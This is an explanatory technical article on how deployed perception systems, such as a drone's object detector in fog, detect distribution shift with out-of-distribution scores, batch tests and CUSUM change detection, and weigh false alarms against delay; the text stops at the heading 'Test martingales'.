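# How deployed perception systems detect a changed environment, switch models and alert their operators

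## Perception models and the ways their environment can change

A perception model is a trained model that turns sensor data into a description of a scene. The data may come from a camera, a radar, a lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses), or several sensors together. The output depends on the task. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, an object detector draws a box around each object, and a segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road, grass or roof. Cars, drones, aircraft landing aids and medical scanners use these models, and other software or a person acts on the output.

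A simple case is a drone that films the ground and must keep away from people and vehicles. For each object, its detector outputs a box, a label such as "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The drone's software ignores any box with a score below a set threshold. The drone takes off in clear air and flies into fog some minutes later.

Developers train the detector on many thousands of images in which people have marked the objects, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the marks. If those images show only clear days, training does not determine how the detector responds to fog. Developers may also keep a reference set of data from normal conditions to compare with new data. This set can be part of the training data or recordings from an early period of use.

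### Why a wrong output can carry high confidence

The confidence score would be a natural warning sign if it fell whenever the model was out of its depth. Often it does not. Many networks compute a raw score z for each class and convert the raw scores with the softmax formula, which for class k is

p(k) = e^z(k) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(K)).

Softmax outputs are positive and add up to one, so they look like probabilities. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues describe softmax as a mere normalisation step that often yields overconfident predictions. One reason is that softmax uses only the differences between raw scores. Scores of 8, 2 and 1 give the top class a confidence of 0.997, and so do scores of 1, −5 and −6. An image that barely resembles any class can therefore still be labelled "car" with near certainty.

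The formula also cannot return "none of these". Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a street-scene model with no training class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the model cannot label the dog's pixels correctly. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) attributes such errors to extrapolation, in which the network applies its learned patterns to data they do not fit.

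Missed objects are even harder to catch. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar-based detectors, points out that a missed object may leave no candidate detection at all, so there is no low score to notice. For example, the drone's detector could report an empty field when a car is standing in it. A normal-looking image doesn't guarantee a reliable output either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes inputs that look valid and produce a confident output even though the internal network features that the output normally depends on are missing.

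### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for the input, such as an image, and y for the true answer, such as the objects in it. P(x) is then the probability of meeting a given input, P(y) the probability of a given answer, and P(y | x) the probability of an answer once the input is known. The joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

A distribution shift is any difference between P(x, y) in use and P(x, y) in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli of the University of York, classifies shifts by which factor of P(x, y) has changed.

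In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. One example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images differ, but the correct label for a car is still "car".

In a label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose the drone moves from a city to farmland, where tractors are common and taxis are rare. Tractors look the same as before, but a detector tuned to city traffic may now output "truck" too often.

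In a concept shift, the distribution of the inputs stays the same but P(y | x) changes. For example, a road authority might change what a sign requires of drivers without changing its design, so the old answer would be wrong for the same images.

The type of shift determines whether a monitoring system can detect it from images alone. Since P(x) is the sum of P(x | y) · P(y) over all answers y, a label shift usually changes the distribution of images too, and comparing new images with the reference set can reveal it. A pure concept shift does not change the distribution of images, so detecting it requires true answers or information that the rule has changed.

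Researchers do not agree on terms for these changes. Hodge and colleagues call the appearance of a new class a label shift, whereas Ferreira and colleagues call it novelty. Hodge and colleagues also use "semantic shift" to cover both label and concept shift. Ferreira and colleagues use it for known objects that look unfamiliar or appear in an unusual setting, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained on summer data.

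Fog is normally filed under covariate shift, and a standard formula describes what it does to an image. If J is the brightness of a point in clear air, d its distance, A the brightness of the fog itself and β the density of the fog, the camera records

I = J · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd)).

As β or d grows, the first term fades and the whole image approaches the same grey. At that extreme, the change is no longer only a covariate shift, because P(y | x) changes too. A plain grey image may show empty concrete in clear air but hide a car in thick fog, and training cannot restore the lost information. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag observed this limit in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), where they added artificial fog at ten densities to footage of drones filmed from the ground. Training on foggy images improved detection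 at every density, but detection still collapsed in the thickest fog.

### Passing oddities, lasting changes and broken sensors

A bird that crosses a drone's lens spoils a frame or two, which the drone can discard, but fog spoils every frame until the drone leaves it or the weather clears. Each image from the edge of a fog bank may look only slightly unusual, while fifty in a row leave little doubt that the environment has changed. Some detection methods therefore score single inputs, and others test whole batches.

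Changes also differ in pace. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a robot's warehouse, which alters every image at once, with the slow growth of plants around an agricultural robot. Some changes recur; for example, night falls daily, and a harbour may have fog most mornings in spring. A model that handles a recurring condition is worth keeping because the system can use it again.

A perception model's inputs can also change when the environment has not. Ferreira and colleagues list defective pixels and sensor noise beside weather and lighting as causes of covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues add a camera mounting that wears and vibrates, or a software module that supplies Celsius where the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. Condensation on the lens can look much like fog to the drone's detector, but it needs a different remedy, since climbing out of a fog bank does not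 clear the lens. A second camera helps to distinguish the two, because fog dims both views while condensation on one lens dims only that camera's view.

### The operating domain

Safety engineers specify the conditions in which a perception model is meant to work, because no developer can promise that it works everywhere. These conditions are called the operational design domain, or operating domain for short. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from the European aviation regulator EASA, which defines the domain as the conditions under which a given AI component is designed to function as intended, including environment, geography and time of day. The paper's test case is a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its domain includes a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical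 miles, set ranges for the aircraft's angles, a fully visible runway, and clear daylight without fog or rain.

Road regulation is now based on the same idea. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, manufacturers must show that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver across its operating domain, and that it can perform a safe fallback manoeuvre. One of the two legal texts, draft Regulation 185, is still in a waiting period. The Secretary-General received it on 28 July, and six months must pass before it counts as adopted (United Nations, 2026).

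An input outside a model's domain is different from a rare input inside it. Hodge and colleagues explain the difference with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, while a European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside it, though the detector may fail on that sign because it had too few examples. The detector may also fail on a sign with plenty of examples because training arrived at a solution that gets that sign wrong.

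Responsibility also depends on whether the system is inside its domain. Outside the domain, the safety argument no longer applies, and the system should fall back even if the model is performing well. Inside it, the system is supposed to cope, and if it fails on a rare sign, the developers have to fix the problem. For example, if a drone's approval requires three kilometres of visibility, thick fog takes it out of its domain, whatever its detector outputs. A hot-air balloon on a clear day doesn't take the drone out of its domain, so the system is still expected to handle it.

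The limits of the domain are easier to define than to check in flight. Dario and colleagues found that only about 64 percent of the training images in their public runway dataset fell within the permitted positions and angles. The dataset held no record of the weather, so their domain monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude. It could not have detected fog, which the domain explicitly excludes.

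### The chain of decisions

When the drone enters the fog, its perception system must determine whether something has changed, whether the change matters, what should replace the current model, and who must be told. Each of these decisions can go wrong in its own ways.

Deployed systems detect a changed environment with a runtime monitor, software that runs beside the perception model and raises an alert. Schotschneider and colleagues sort monitors by what they examine. Monitors of the input catch obvious anomalies but struggle with subtle ones. Monitors of the network's internal values give more insight but can need a lot of computing power. Monitors of the output need little computing power but are unreliable when the network is overconfident. No single type covers every risk, in their assessment, and combining types has drawbacks. Dario and colleagues ran three monitors in sequence on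 ordinary runway images, about 20 percent of which the detector got wrong. Together the monitors caught just under half of the faulty cases, but they also rejected about 39 percent of the images that the detector had handled correctly. Ferreira and colleagues are cautious about the whole literature because published results conflict and one comparison found that several methods performed worse than their original papers had reported.

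Hodge and colleagues stress that unfamiliar data need not be unsafe, so an alarm about a changed environment does not necessarily signal danger. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog at three strengths, the share of images with an error rose from 20 percent to 24, 26 and 29 percent. In the thickest fog, a monitor of simple image properties such as brightness rejected about 95 of every 100 images, including 67 of the 71 that the detector had got right. That may be acceptable for a landing system whose domain excludes fog, but it would ground a drone that works in a foggy valley most of the time.

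Levy Birkental and colleagues got a far worse result. Their detector, trained on clear images, lost 96 percent of its mean average precision (a standard measure that penalises missed and false detections) between clear air and the thickest fog, with most of the loss in light to moderate fog. The two experiments use different measures and different fog, and theirs puts the densest fog at the centre of the image, where most of its targets are, which probably exaggerates the damage. Still, an operator cannot tell from the presence of fog alone whether a model is failing. The operator needs to know whether the shift is harmful, meaning that it raises the model's error by more than a stated tolerance.

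If it does, the system needs a better alternative. A general model is trained on all conditions together, and a specialist model is trained for one of them. In the experiment by Levy Birkental and colleagues, a model trained on clear and foggy images raised its score in fog by up to 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lost 9.1 percent of its accuracy in clear air. A drone that carried both a fog specialist and its ordinary detector could avoid that loss if it switched between them at the right times. Removing haze from the images before detection is a weaker option. In *HazyDet* (2024), a benchmark of drone images, even the best haze-removal programs could not match detectors trained directly on hazy images.

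Another option is sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. Fog lowers the contrast of camera images and makes lidar returns sparse and unstable, as *ObsDriveBench* (2026) summarises, while radar is less affected but gives only coarse shapes. When no available model or sensor is good enough, the system needs a fallback, a behaviour meant to be safe, such as slowing, stopping or handing over control. The fallback needs to be designed as carefully as the detector. Ferreira and colleagues note that most monitoring studies go no further than raising a simple flag, and that the usual fallbacks can be dangerous: an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway, and a handover to a human driver is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction.

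The drone's operator also has little time to react. At 15 metres a second, the drone flies 150 metres while a monitor collects ten seconds of images, and the operator must then read the alert, understand it and act. Other people need the information later. If the fog returns every week, the developers may have to retrain the model and its monitor, and the safety engineers may have to revise the operating domain and the safety argument based on it.

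## Scores for single inputs and tests on batches of inputs

A runtime monitor can check for a changed environment in one image at a time or in many images together. An out-of-distribution score measures how different a single input looks from the training data. A window test compares a batch of recent inputs, called the window, with the reference set and gives one result for the batch. Both methods usually use data from inside the perception model.

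### From pixels to features

Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparing images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and two clear-day images of the same road differ in most of them if the drone has moved a metre. Detectors therefore use numbers that the network computes from the image. In an image classifier, a series of layers turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and a final layer turns the features into one raw score, or logit, per class. ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network, has 512 features. Training favours features that help to tell the classes apart and does little to preserve other information about the image.

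Before deployment, developers run the reference set through the network and store its features, or a summary such as the average for each class. In use, the monitor copies each new image's features from just before the final layer. It either scores that image or adds the features to the current window, and raises an alert if the result crosses a limit. The network computes the features anyway, so monitoring adds little computation.

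This compression can also hide a change, because many different images produce the same features, as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out in *Failing Loudly*. They guessed that a change would hardly ever be hidden this way unless an attacker arranged it. Later experiments with unfamiliar animals, described below, suggest that it happens without an attacker too.

### Four scores for one image

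The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability, the confidence of the top class:

MSP(x) = max p(k), over all classes k.

A low score suggests an unfamiliar image. The score's weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 8, 2 and 1 give the same confidence as logits of 1, −5 and −6.

The maximum logit avoids this by skipping the softmax step:

MaxLogit(x) = max z(k), over all classes k.

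It is 8 for the first set of logits and 1 for the second. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that familiar images tend to have a higher top logit than unfamiliar ones, and lower logits for the other classes. The paper explains this pattern by modeling an unfamiliar image's features as a noisy mixture of two known classes, so the image only partly matches each one.

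The energy score combines all the logits:

Energy(x) = ln(e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(K)).

Some papers define the energy with a minus sign in front. When one class dominates, the energy is almost equal to the maximum logit (8.003 and 1.003 in the example). It is higher than the maximum logit when several classes compete, so three logits of 5 give an energy of 6.1. The three scores are linked by ln MSP = MaxLogit − Energy. The subtraction removes the overall level of the logits, so MSP reflects only the top class's lead over the others.

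All three scores depend only on the logits. *CORE* (2026), a paper proposing a combined score, calls this a blind spot. The final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, so the features can change in ways that leave every logit the same.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features directly. If f is the list of features of the new image, μ(c) the average features of class c in the training data, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, the score is

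M(x) = min (f − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ(c)), over all classes c.

A high value means the image is far from every known class. The matrix Σ⁻¹ weights each deviation by how unusual it is. If one feature normally has a standard deviation of 10 and another, unrelated feature has a standard deviation of 1, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the score for the first feature and 25 for the second. According to *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026), scaling every feature list to the same length improves scores of this kind.

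A score needs a limit before it can trigger an alert, and developers normally set the limit from normal images that they kept out of training. If they want to flag at most 5 percent of normal images, they choose the value that 5 percent of these images exceed. A more careful version ranks the new score among n held-out normal scores and computes

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1).

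Alerting whenever p is at most 0.05 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent, as long as new normal images come from the same source as the held-out ones.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scores without choosing a limit. It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores as more unusual than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

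The weighting in the Mahalanobis distance can make some unusual inputs harder to detect. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks, then tested whether 40 detection methods could flag ink. With ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.77 for red ink, which resembles the lesions, but 0.64 for green, purple and black ink, which resemble them less. The researchers argue that colour already varies a lot in the network's features, so the distance gives little weight to an unusual colour. Removing five colour-sensitive directions from the features raised the AUROC for green, purple and black ink to 0.76, but removing ten made detection worse for every colour.

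### Three tests for a batch

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test examines one feature at a time. Let F(v) be the share of images whose value for that feature is at most v. The statistic is the largest gap between the window and the reference set:

D = max |F_new(v) − F_ref(v)|, over all values v.

For example, suppose half the reference images have a value of at most 0.3 on one feature, while 15 of the 16 images in a foggy window do. If no other value gives a larger gap, D is 0.44. For a single feature, a window of 16 and a large reference set, a gap above roughly 0.33 is significant at the 5 percent level. But a network with 512 features needs 512 tests, and some would exceed that threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which raises the required gap to more than 0.5, so the foggy window no longer triggers an alert on this feature alone.

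Testing features separately can also miss a change in how they vary together. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for monitoring data, gives the example of a faulty sensor whose noise becomes correlated across channels while each channel looks normal by itself. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole feature lists and can detect this. It uses a similarity function such as

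k(a, b) = e^(−‖a − b‖² / σ),

which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between the images. The statistic is then

MMD² = average k(new, new′) + average k(ref, ref′) − 2 · average k(new, ref).

If the window and the reference set come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To find out how large the result could be by chance, the software mixes all the images, splits them at random many times and recomputes the statistic for each split. It reports a shift if the original value exceeds, say, 95 percent of the values from the random splits. The number of image pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so large batches take a lot of computation.

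A third method trains a small classifier to distinguish old data from new. The software labels the reference images 0 and the window images 1, trains on half of each set and tests on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier does no better than chance. With 100 test images, 60 correct answers would be enough for an alert at the 5 percent level, but with 16 test images the classifier would need 12. The classifier also shows which new images differ most from the old, which helps engineers identify the change. The drawback is that the software has to train a classifier for every window.

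### How many images a test needs

The usual starting point for this work is a comparison by Rabanser and colleagues of such tests on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. They added noise to the test images, rotated, shifted or zoomed them, altered them deliberately to fool the classifier, or removed some or all of the images of one class. They varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected, and counted how often each method detected the change. The table gives the detection rates for the best version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and MMD tests and for the trained classifier.

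| New images | Kolmogorov-Smirnov on softmax outputs | MMD on compressed images | Classifier of old and new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | not run | 67% |

The best overall method ran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the classifier's softmax outputs. These outputs may be overconfident for a single image, but their distribution over a batch still shifts when the data change. A deployed classifier can therefore be used to detect shift without retraining.

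The averages cover very different cases. The method detected 54 percent of strong changes with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same share of weak ones. With 100 images, it detected 64 percent of changes that affected every image, but 25 percent of those that affected one in ten. Single-input scores are better suited to finding a few strange images in a normal batch.

The tests also detected harmless changes. In the handwritten digits, the sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right, which distinguishes them from those in the test images, although researchers generally treat the split as random. In another trial, the training photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other. The test detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. A window test alone cannot distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones, so an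 estimate of the model's accuracy is also needed.

### A comparison on aerial images

The digit and object images were tiny, and most of the changes to them were artificial. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) reports a test closer to drone work. The researchers trained scene classifiers on RESISC45, a public collection of aerial images, and tested them on two others, AID and UC Merced. They kept only the classes that the collections shared, so the test images came from new places and cameras but showed no new kinds of scene.

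The shift lowered every model's accuracy. ResNet-18 fell from 98.21 to 84.37 percent on UC Merced and from 97.47 to 88.21 percent on AID. The larger ViT-B/16 lost less, falling from 98.84 to 91.47 percent on UC Merced and from 97.89 to 93.34 percent on AID.

Almansour and Tonguz then tried to detect the shift with three open-source tools. One of these, PyTorch-OOD, supplied six single-input scores, and the table shows their results for ResNet-18 on UC Merced. NCI is another feature-based score, while ReAct and ASH adjust the network's internal values before scoring. The FPR95 column gives the error rate on one group of images when the limit is set to classify 95 percent of the other group correctly.

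| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.724 | 83.0% | 0.248 ms |
| Maximum logit | 0.726 | 83.4% | 0.146 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.773 | 85.4% | 3.705 ms |
| NCI | 0.726 | 88.0% | 0.674 ms |
| ReAct | 0.732 | 83.9% | 0.687 ms |
| ASH | 0.713 | 84.5% | 0.986 ms |

All six scores are fast, but none is accurate enough to rely on for a single image. The Mahalanobis distance had the best AUROC and took about 25 times as long to compute as the maximum logit.

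The other two tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, ran window tests on batches of 16, 32 and 64 images. Alibi-Detect offered the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and MMD tests, a related comparison of densities, and the Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the two curves instead of taking the largest gap. NannyML offered its own Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and three other distance measures. Larger windows generally improved detection, but by very different amounts. The Cramér-von Mises test had a consistently high detection rate for the UC Merced shift even with 16 images, whereas NannyML's Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, did poorly on small windows. The ranking of the tests also changed with the network and the target collection, so a developer cannot assume that the top-ranked test will be the best one for a different system.

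The published detection rate is the share of shifted windows that a test flagged. A test that flagged every window would score 100 percent, so a developer also needs to measure false alarms on normal windows before choosing a test.

A test's speed depended on its implementation as well as its statistical method. Alibi-Detect's Kolmogorov-Smirnov test ran faster than NannyML's version. MMD requires more computation but took less time than the tests that ran on the CPU, because it used the GPU. That GPU was a Tesla T4, which is made for servers, so the timings may differ on a drone's onboard computer.

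The timings leave out the network's own processing, data loading and, for window tests, the wait for the window to fill. Almansour and Tonguz excluded the wait because it depends on how fast images arrive, but they count it as part of the time to detection, the delay from the start of a shift to the alarm. For a drone, the wait can be by far the largest part of that delay. At one image a second, a window of 16 images takes 16 seconds to fill, during which a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 240 metres. A window of 64 takes 64 seconds, during which the drone covers 960 metres.

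### Why a batch reveals more than one image

A short calculation shows why window tests can succeed where single-input scores are weak. Assume that the scores of normal images follow a bell curve, and that the scores of shifted images follow a bell curve of the same width with a higher average. If the two averages are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Mahalanobis result of 0.773 corresponds to a d of about 1.06, so the curves overlap heavily. With a limit that allows 5 percent false alarms, the monitor would catch only about 28 percent of shifted images.

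If the monitor averages the scores of n independent images, the mean scores for normal and shifted images stay the same, but the spread around them shrinks by a factor of √n. With 16 images, the separation between the means grows fourfold, to about 4.2 standard deviations, and a limit set for 5 percent false alarms catches more than 99 percent of shifted 16-image windows. The tests in Alibi-Detect and NannyML compare distributions of features instead of averaging one score, but they benefit from the same effect.

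The measured scores do not quite fit the assumed curves. Two bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.773 would give an FPR95 of about 72 percent, but Almansour and Tonguz measured 85 percent. The mismatch matters less for windows, because averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve more closely than single scores do. Unequal widths would still change the exact figures.

Independence is a bigger problem for a drone. Its consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so if one frame has a high score because of an odd-looking roof, the next frame probably does too. If the scores of any two frames in the window have a correlation of ρ, the separation becomes

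d · √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

If the correlation ρ between frames is 0.5, 16 frames are worth about two independent images, and the separation is about 1.5 instead of 4.2. Adding frames hardly helps. A limit set for a 5 percent false alarm rate with independent frames gives a rate of about 29 percent with these. A window filled over one field can differ from the reference set simply because it contains only that field.

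Rabanser and colleagues listed the correlation between neighbouring time steps as an open problem. They used separate images, as Almansour and Tonguz did with aerial photographs, and these are closer to independent samples than video frames are. Spacing the frames further apart reduces the correlation, but each batch then takes longer to collect. Repeating the test throughout a flight also creates more chances of a false alarm.

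### What the scores measure

Averaging helps only if the score responds to the change. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the common scores have a flaw that a better formula cannot fix. Training a network to separate cars from trucks does not require it to learn what separates both from dogs. If a dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the network may confidently label it a truck. The Mahalanobis distance measures whether features are unusual, and softmax-based scores measure uncertainty among the known labels. Neither gives the probability that the image came from a different distribution.

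A ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks demonstrates the problem with features. It reached 95 percent accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Scores based on logits failed in another way. Photographs from the training distribution that contained several objects made the network unsure, and the scores hardly separated them from images of new classes. Across 14 networks, thresholds on these scores that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average.

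Li and colleagues also estimated how much a better feature score could achieve. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though no real monitor has both in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder collections. Choosing the most useful directions in the features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image worked worse for others, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing what change is coming. They acknowledge that training on large and varied data generally helps, though even the largest network they tested still made errors.

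Whether the model's output is wrong is also a separate question. ResNet-18 still labelled 84 percent of the UC Merced images correctly, so a perfect detector of foreign images would have rejected those along with the 16 percent it mislabelled. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to find unfamiliar data did worse at predicting errors.

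Defenders of the scores reply that a correct label does not make an output trustworthy. Anthony and colleagues argue that a change in appearance can hide the evidence a medical decision needs, and that a monitor should flag such an image even when the model names the right disease, because the model is then right by coincidence. They reject the narrower definition used in papers such as *COOkeD* (2025), in which only new classes count as out-of-distribution because the classifier ought to cope with a changed appearance. Under that definition, a perfect detector would have ignored the whole UC Merced shift. A position paper, *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, gives up the claim that Li and colleagues attack most strongly, that the scores can detect new classes, and recommends using the scores to check a model while it runs.

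Another response is to use two scores. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an output only if two scores each pass their own limit, one for how familiar the image is and one for how likely the label is to be correct. On a standard set of benchmarks, this made classifiers more reliable than a single score did. The gain was clear when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data and marginal when they were similar.

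Faulty benchmarks account for some of the conflicting results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar images included a class from the training data, and correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports the opposite error, inflated gains for detectors that researchers had tuned on the same unfamiliar datasets they later used for testing.

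Li and colleagues' objection is strongest for new objects that resemble known ones, and weaker for changes like dense fog that alter the whole image. For mild changes, they would rather have a model that stays accurate than a monitor that raises an alert. Improving detection can reduce that accuracy. When they trained a network to assign low confidence to unfamiliar images, its accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance fell by more than 10 percent.

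Window tests that use the same features have the same problem. Under the bell-curve assumption, the AUROC of 0.537 for dogs corresponds to a separation of 0.13 standard deviations. A monitor would need about a thousand independent images of dogs to reach the certainty that 16 images give in the aerial example.

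## Raising an alarm on a continuous stream

A drone's monitor has to repeat its window test throughout the flight, because nobody knows in advance when the fog will come, and the risk of a false alarm adds up. If each test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate and the batches are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in w tests is

1 − 0.95^w.

The chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent after 10 tests and 98.4 percent after 81, and it approaches certainty as the flight goes on. On average, the first false alarm comes at the 20th test, which is after 32 seconds if each test uses a separate window of 16 frames and the camera records 10 frames a second.

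Overlapping windows slow the build-up of false alarms but don't prevent it. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated runs of 100 draws from a bell curve that never changed. After every draw from the 20th onwards, they tested whether the average had moved, using all the data so far. The 81 tests in each run shared most of their data, yet about 23 percent of runs contained at least one false alarm. A stricter limit on each test only delays the false alarms. Sequential methods instead treat the whole stream as one test and set the limit based on how the full procedure behaves over time.

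### False alarms and delay

Two averages describe how a detector behaves on a continuous stream. The average run length to false alarm is the mean number of frames before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the mean number of frames between a real change and the alarm, excluding runs in which a false alarm came first. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes a stricter version of the delay, which takes the worst case over all possible change times and all possible histories before the change.

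An average run length does not determine when false alarms occur. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, point out that a test on a sliding window of W frames usually cannot raise an alarm before frame W, is unusually likely to raise a false one from then until frame 2W, and is unusually unlikely to do so afterwards. They use simulations on the reference set to compute a separate limit for each of the first W tests, which keeps the risk of a false alarm constant across frames. They also criticise an earlier method whose false alarms were often orders of magnitude rarer than the user had requested, which made its detection delay much longer than necessary.

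### CUSUM

The best-known sequential method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. It adds up small deviations that would mean little on their own. The monitor first standardises each frame's out-of-distribution score by subtracting the mean of the reference scores and dividing by their standard deviation. The result, x(t), has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal conditions. Starting from S(0) = 0, the monitor then computes

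S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

for every frame and raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds h.

Subtracting k from each score keeps S near zero most of the time in normal conditions. The maximum stops S from going negative. Without it, an hour of normal frames would build up a large negative balance that a real change would have to cancel before it could raise an alarm. Suppose k is 0.5, h is 5, and the scores are 1.2, 0.3, −0.4, 2.0, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.2. S is then 0.7, 0.5, 0, 1.5, 2.6, 4.0 and 5.7, so it passes h and raises the alarm at the seventh frame, although no single score is very unusual. Engineers can estimate that the change began just after the last zero, here at the fourth frame, which helps them find the relevant images.

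To choose h, developers need to know both averages. A formula by the statistician David Siegmund approximates them. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, write it as

average run length = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²),

where b = h + 1.166, Δ = δ − k, and δ is the size of the shift in standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, b is 6.166. If nothing has changed, δ is 0 and Δ is −0.5, and the formula gives about 940 frames. After a shift of one standard deviation, Δ is 0.5 and the result is 10.3 frames. At 10 frames a second, the monitor would therefore catch the shift in about one second, but would also raise a false alarm every 94 seconds. A shift of one standard deviation is close to what the Mahalanobis distance gave for the aerial images in the previous section.

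The table applies the same formula to other values of h.

| h | Delay after a shift of one standard deviation | Average run length to false alarm | The same at 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.3 frames | 338 frames | 34 seconds |
| 5 | 10.3 frames | 938 frames | 94 seconds |
| 6 | 12.3 frames | 2,570 frames | 4.3 minutes |
| 8 | 16.3 frames | 19,100 frames | 32 minutes |
| 10 | 20.3 frames | 141,000 frames | 3.9 hours |
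| 12 | 24.3 frames | 1.04 million frames | 29 hours |

The approximation is good. For the first three rows, the software company SAS publishes more exact run lengths to false alarm of 335, 931 and 2,553 frames.

Each unit of h adds two frames to the delay and multiplies the time between false alarms by roughly 2.7. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives the general pattern that the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows linearly. For the drone, raising h from 5 to 10 adds one second to the delay, or 15 metres of flight, and reduces false alarms from about six per ten-minute flight to one in about 24 flights.

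Raising the limit delays detection much more when the shift is small. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes 142 frames to detect with h = 5 and about 2,070 frames with h = 10, because the average score is still lower than k and the sum keeps falling back to zero. A lower k would suit such shifts better. According to the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), the best k is half the shift that the user wants to detect. With that k, no other method with the same average run length to false alarm detects a shift of that size faster.

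For large shifts, a limit on each frame works just as well as CUSUM. A limit of three standard deviations gives a false alarm about every 741 frames and takes 44 frames on average to catch a shift of one standard deviation, four times as long as CUSUM with h = 5. But it almost always catches a shift of five standard deviations on the first frame, while CUSUM typically takes one or two frames. Bourazas notes that engineers often run both.

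These figures also show how strongly the false alarm rate depends on the reference set. If the reference mean is a quarter of a standard deviation too low, a monitor with h = 5 raises a false alarm every 142 frames instead of every 931. A slight, harmless change in lighting has the same effect.

### Test martingales

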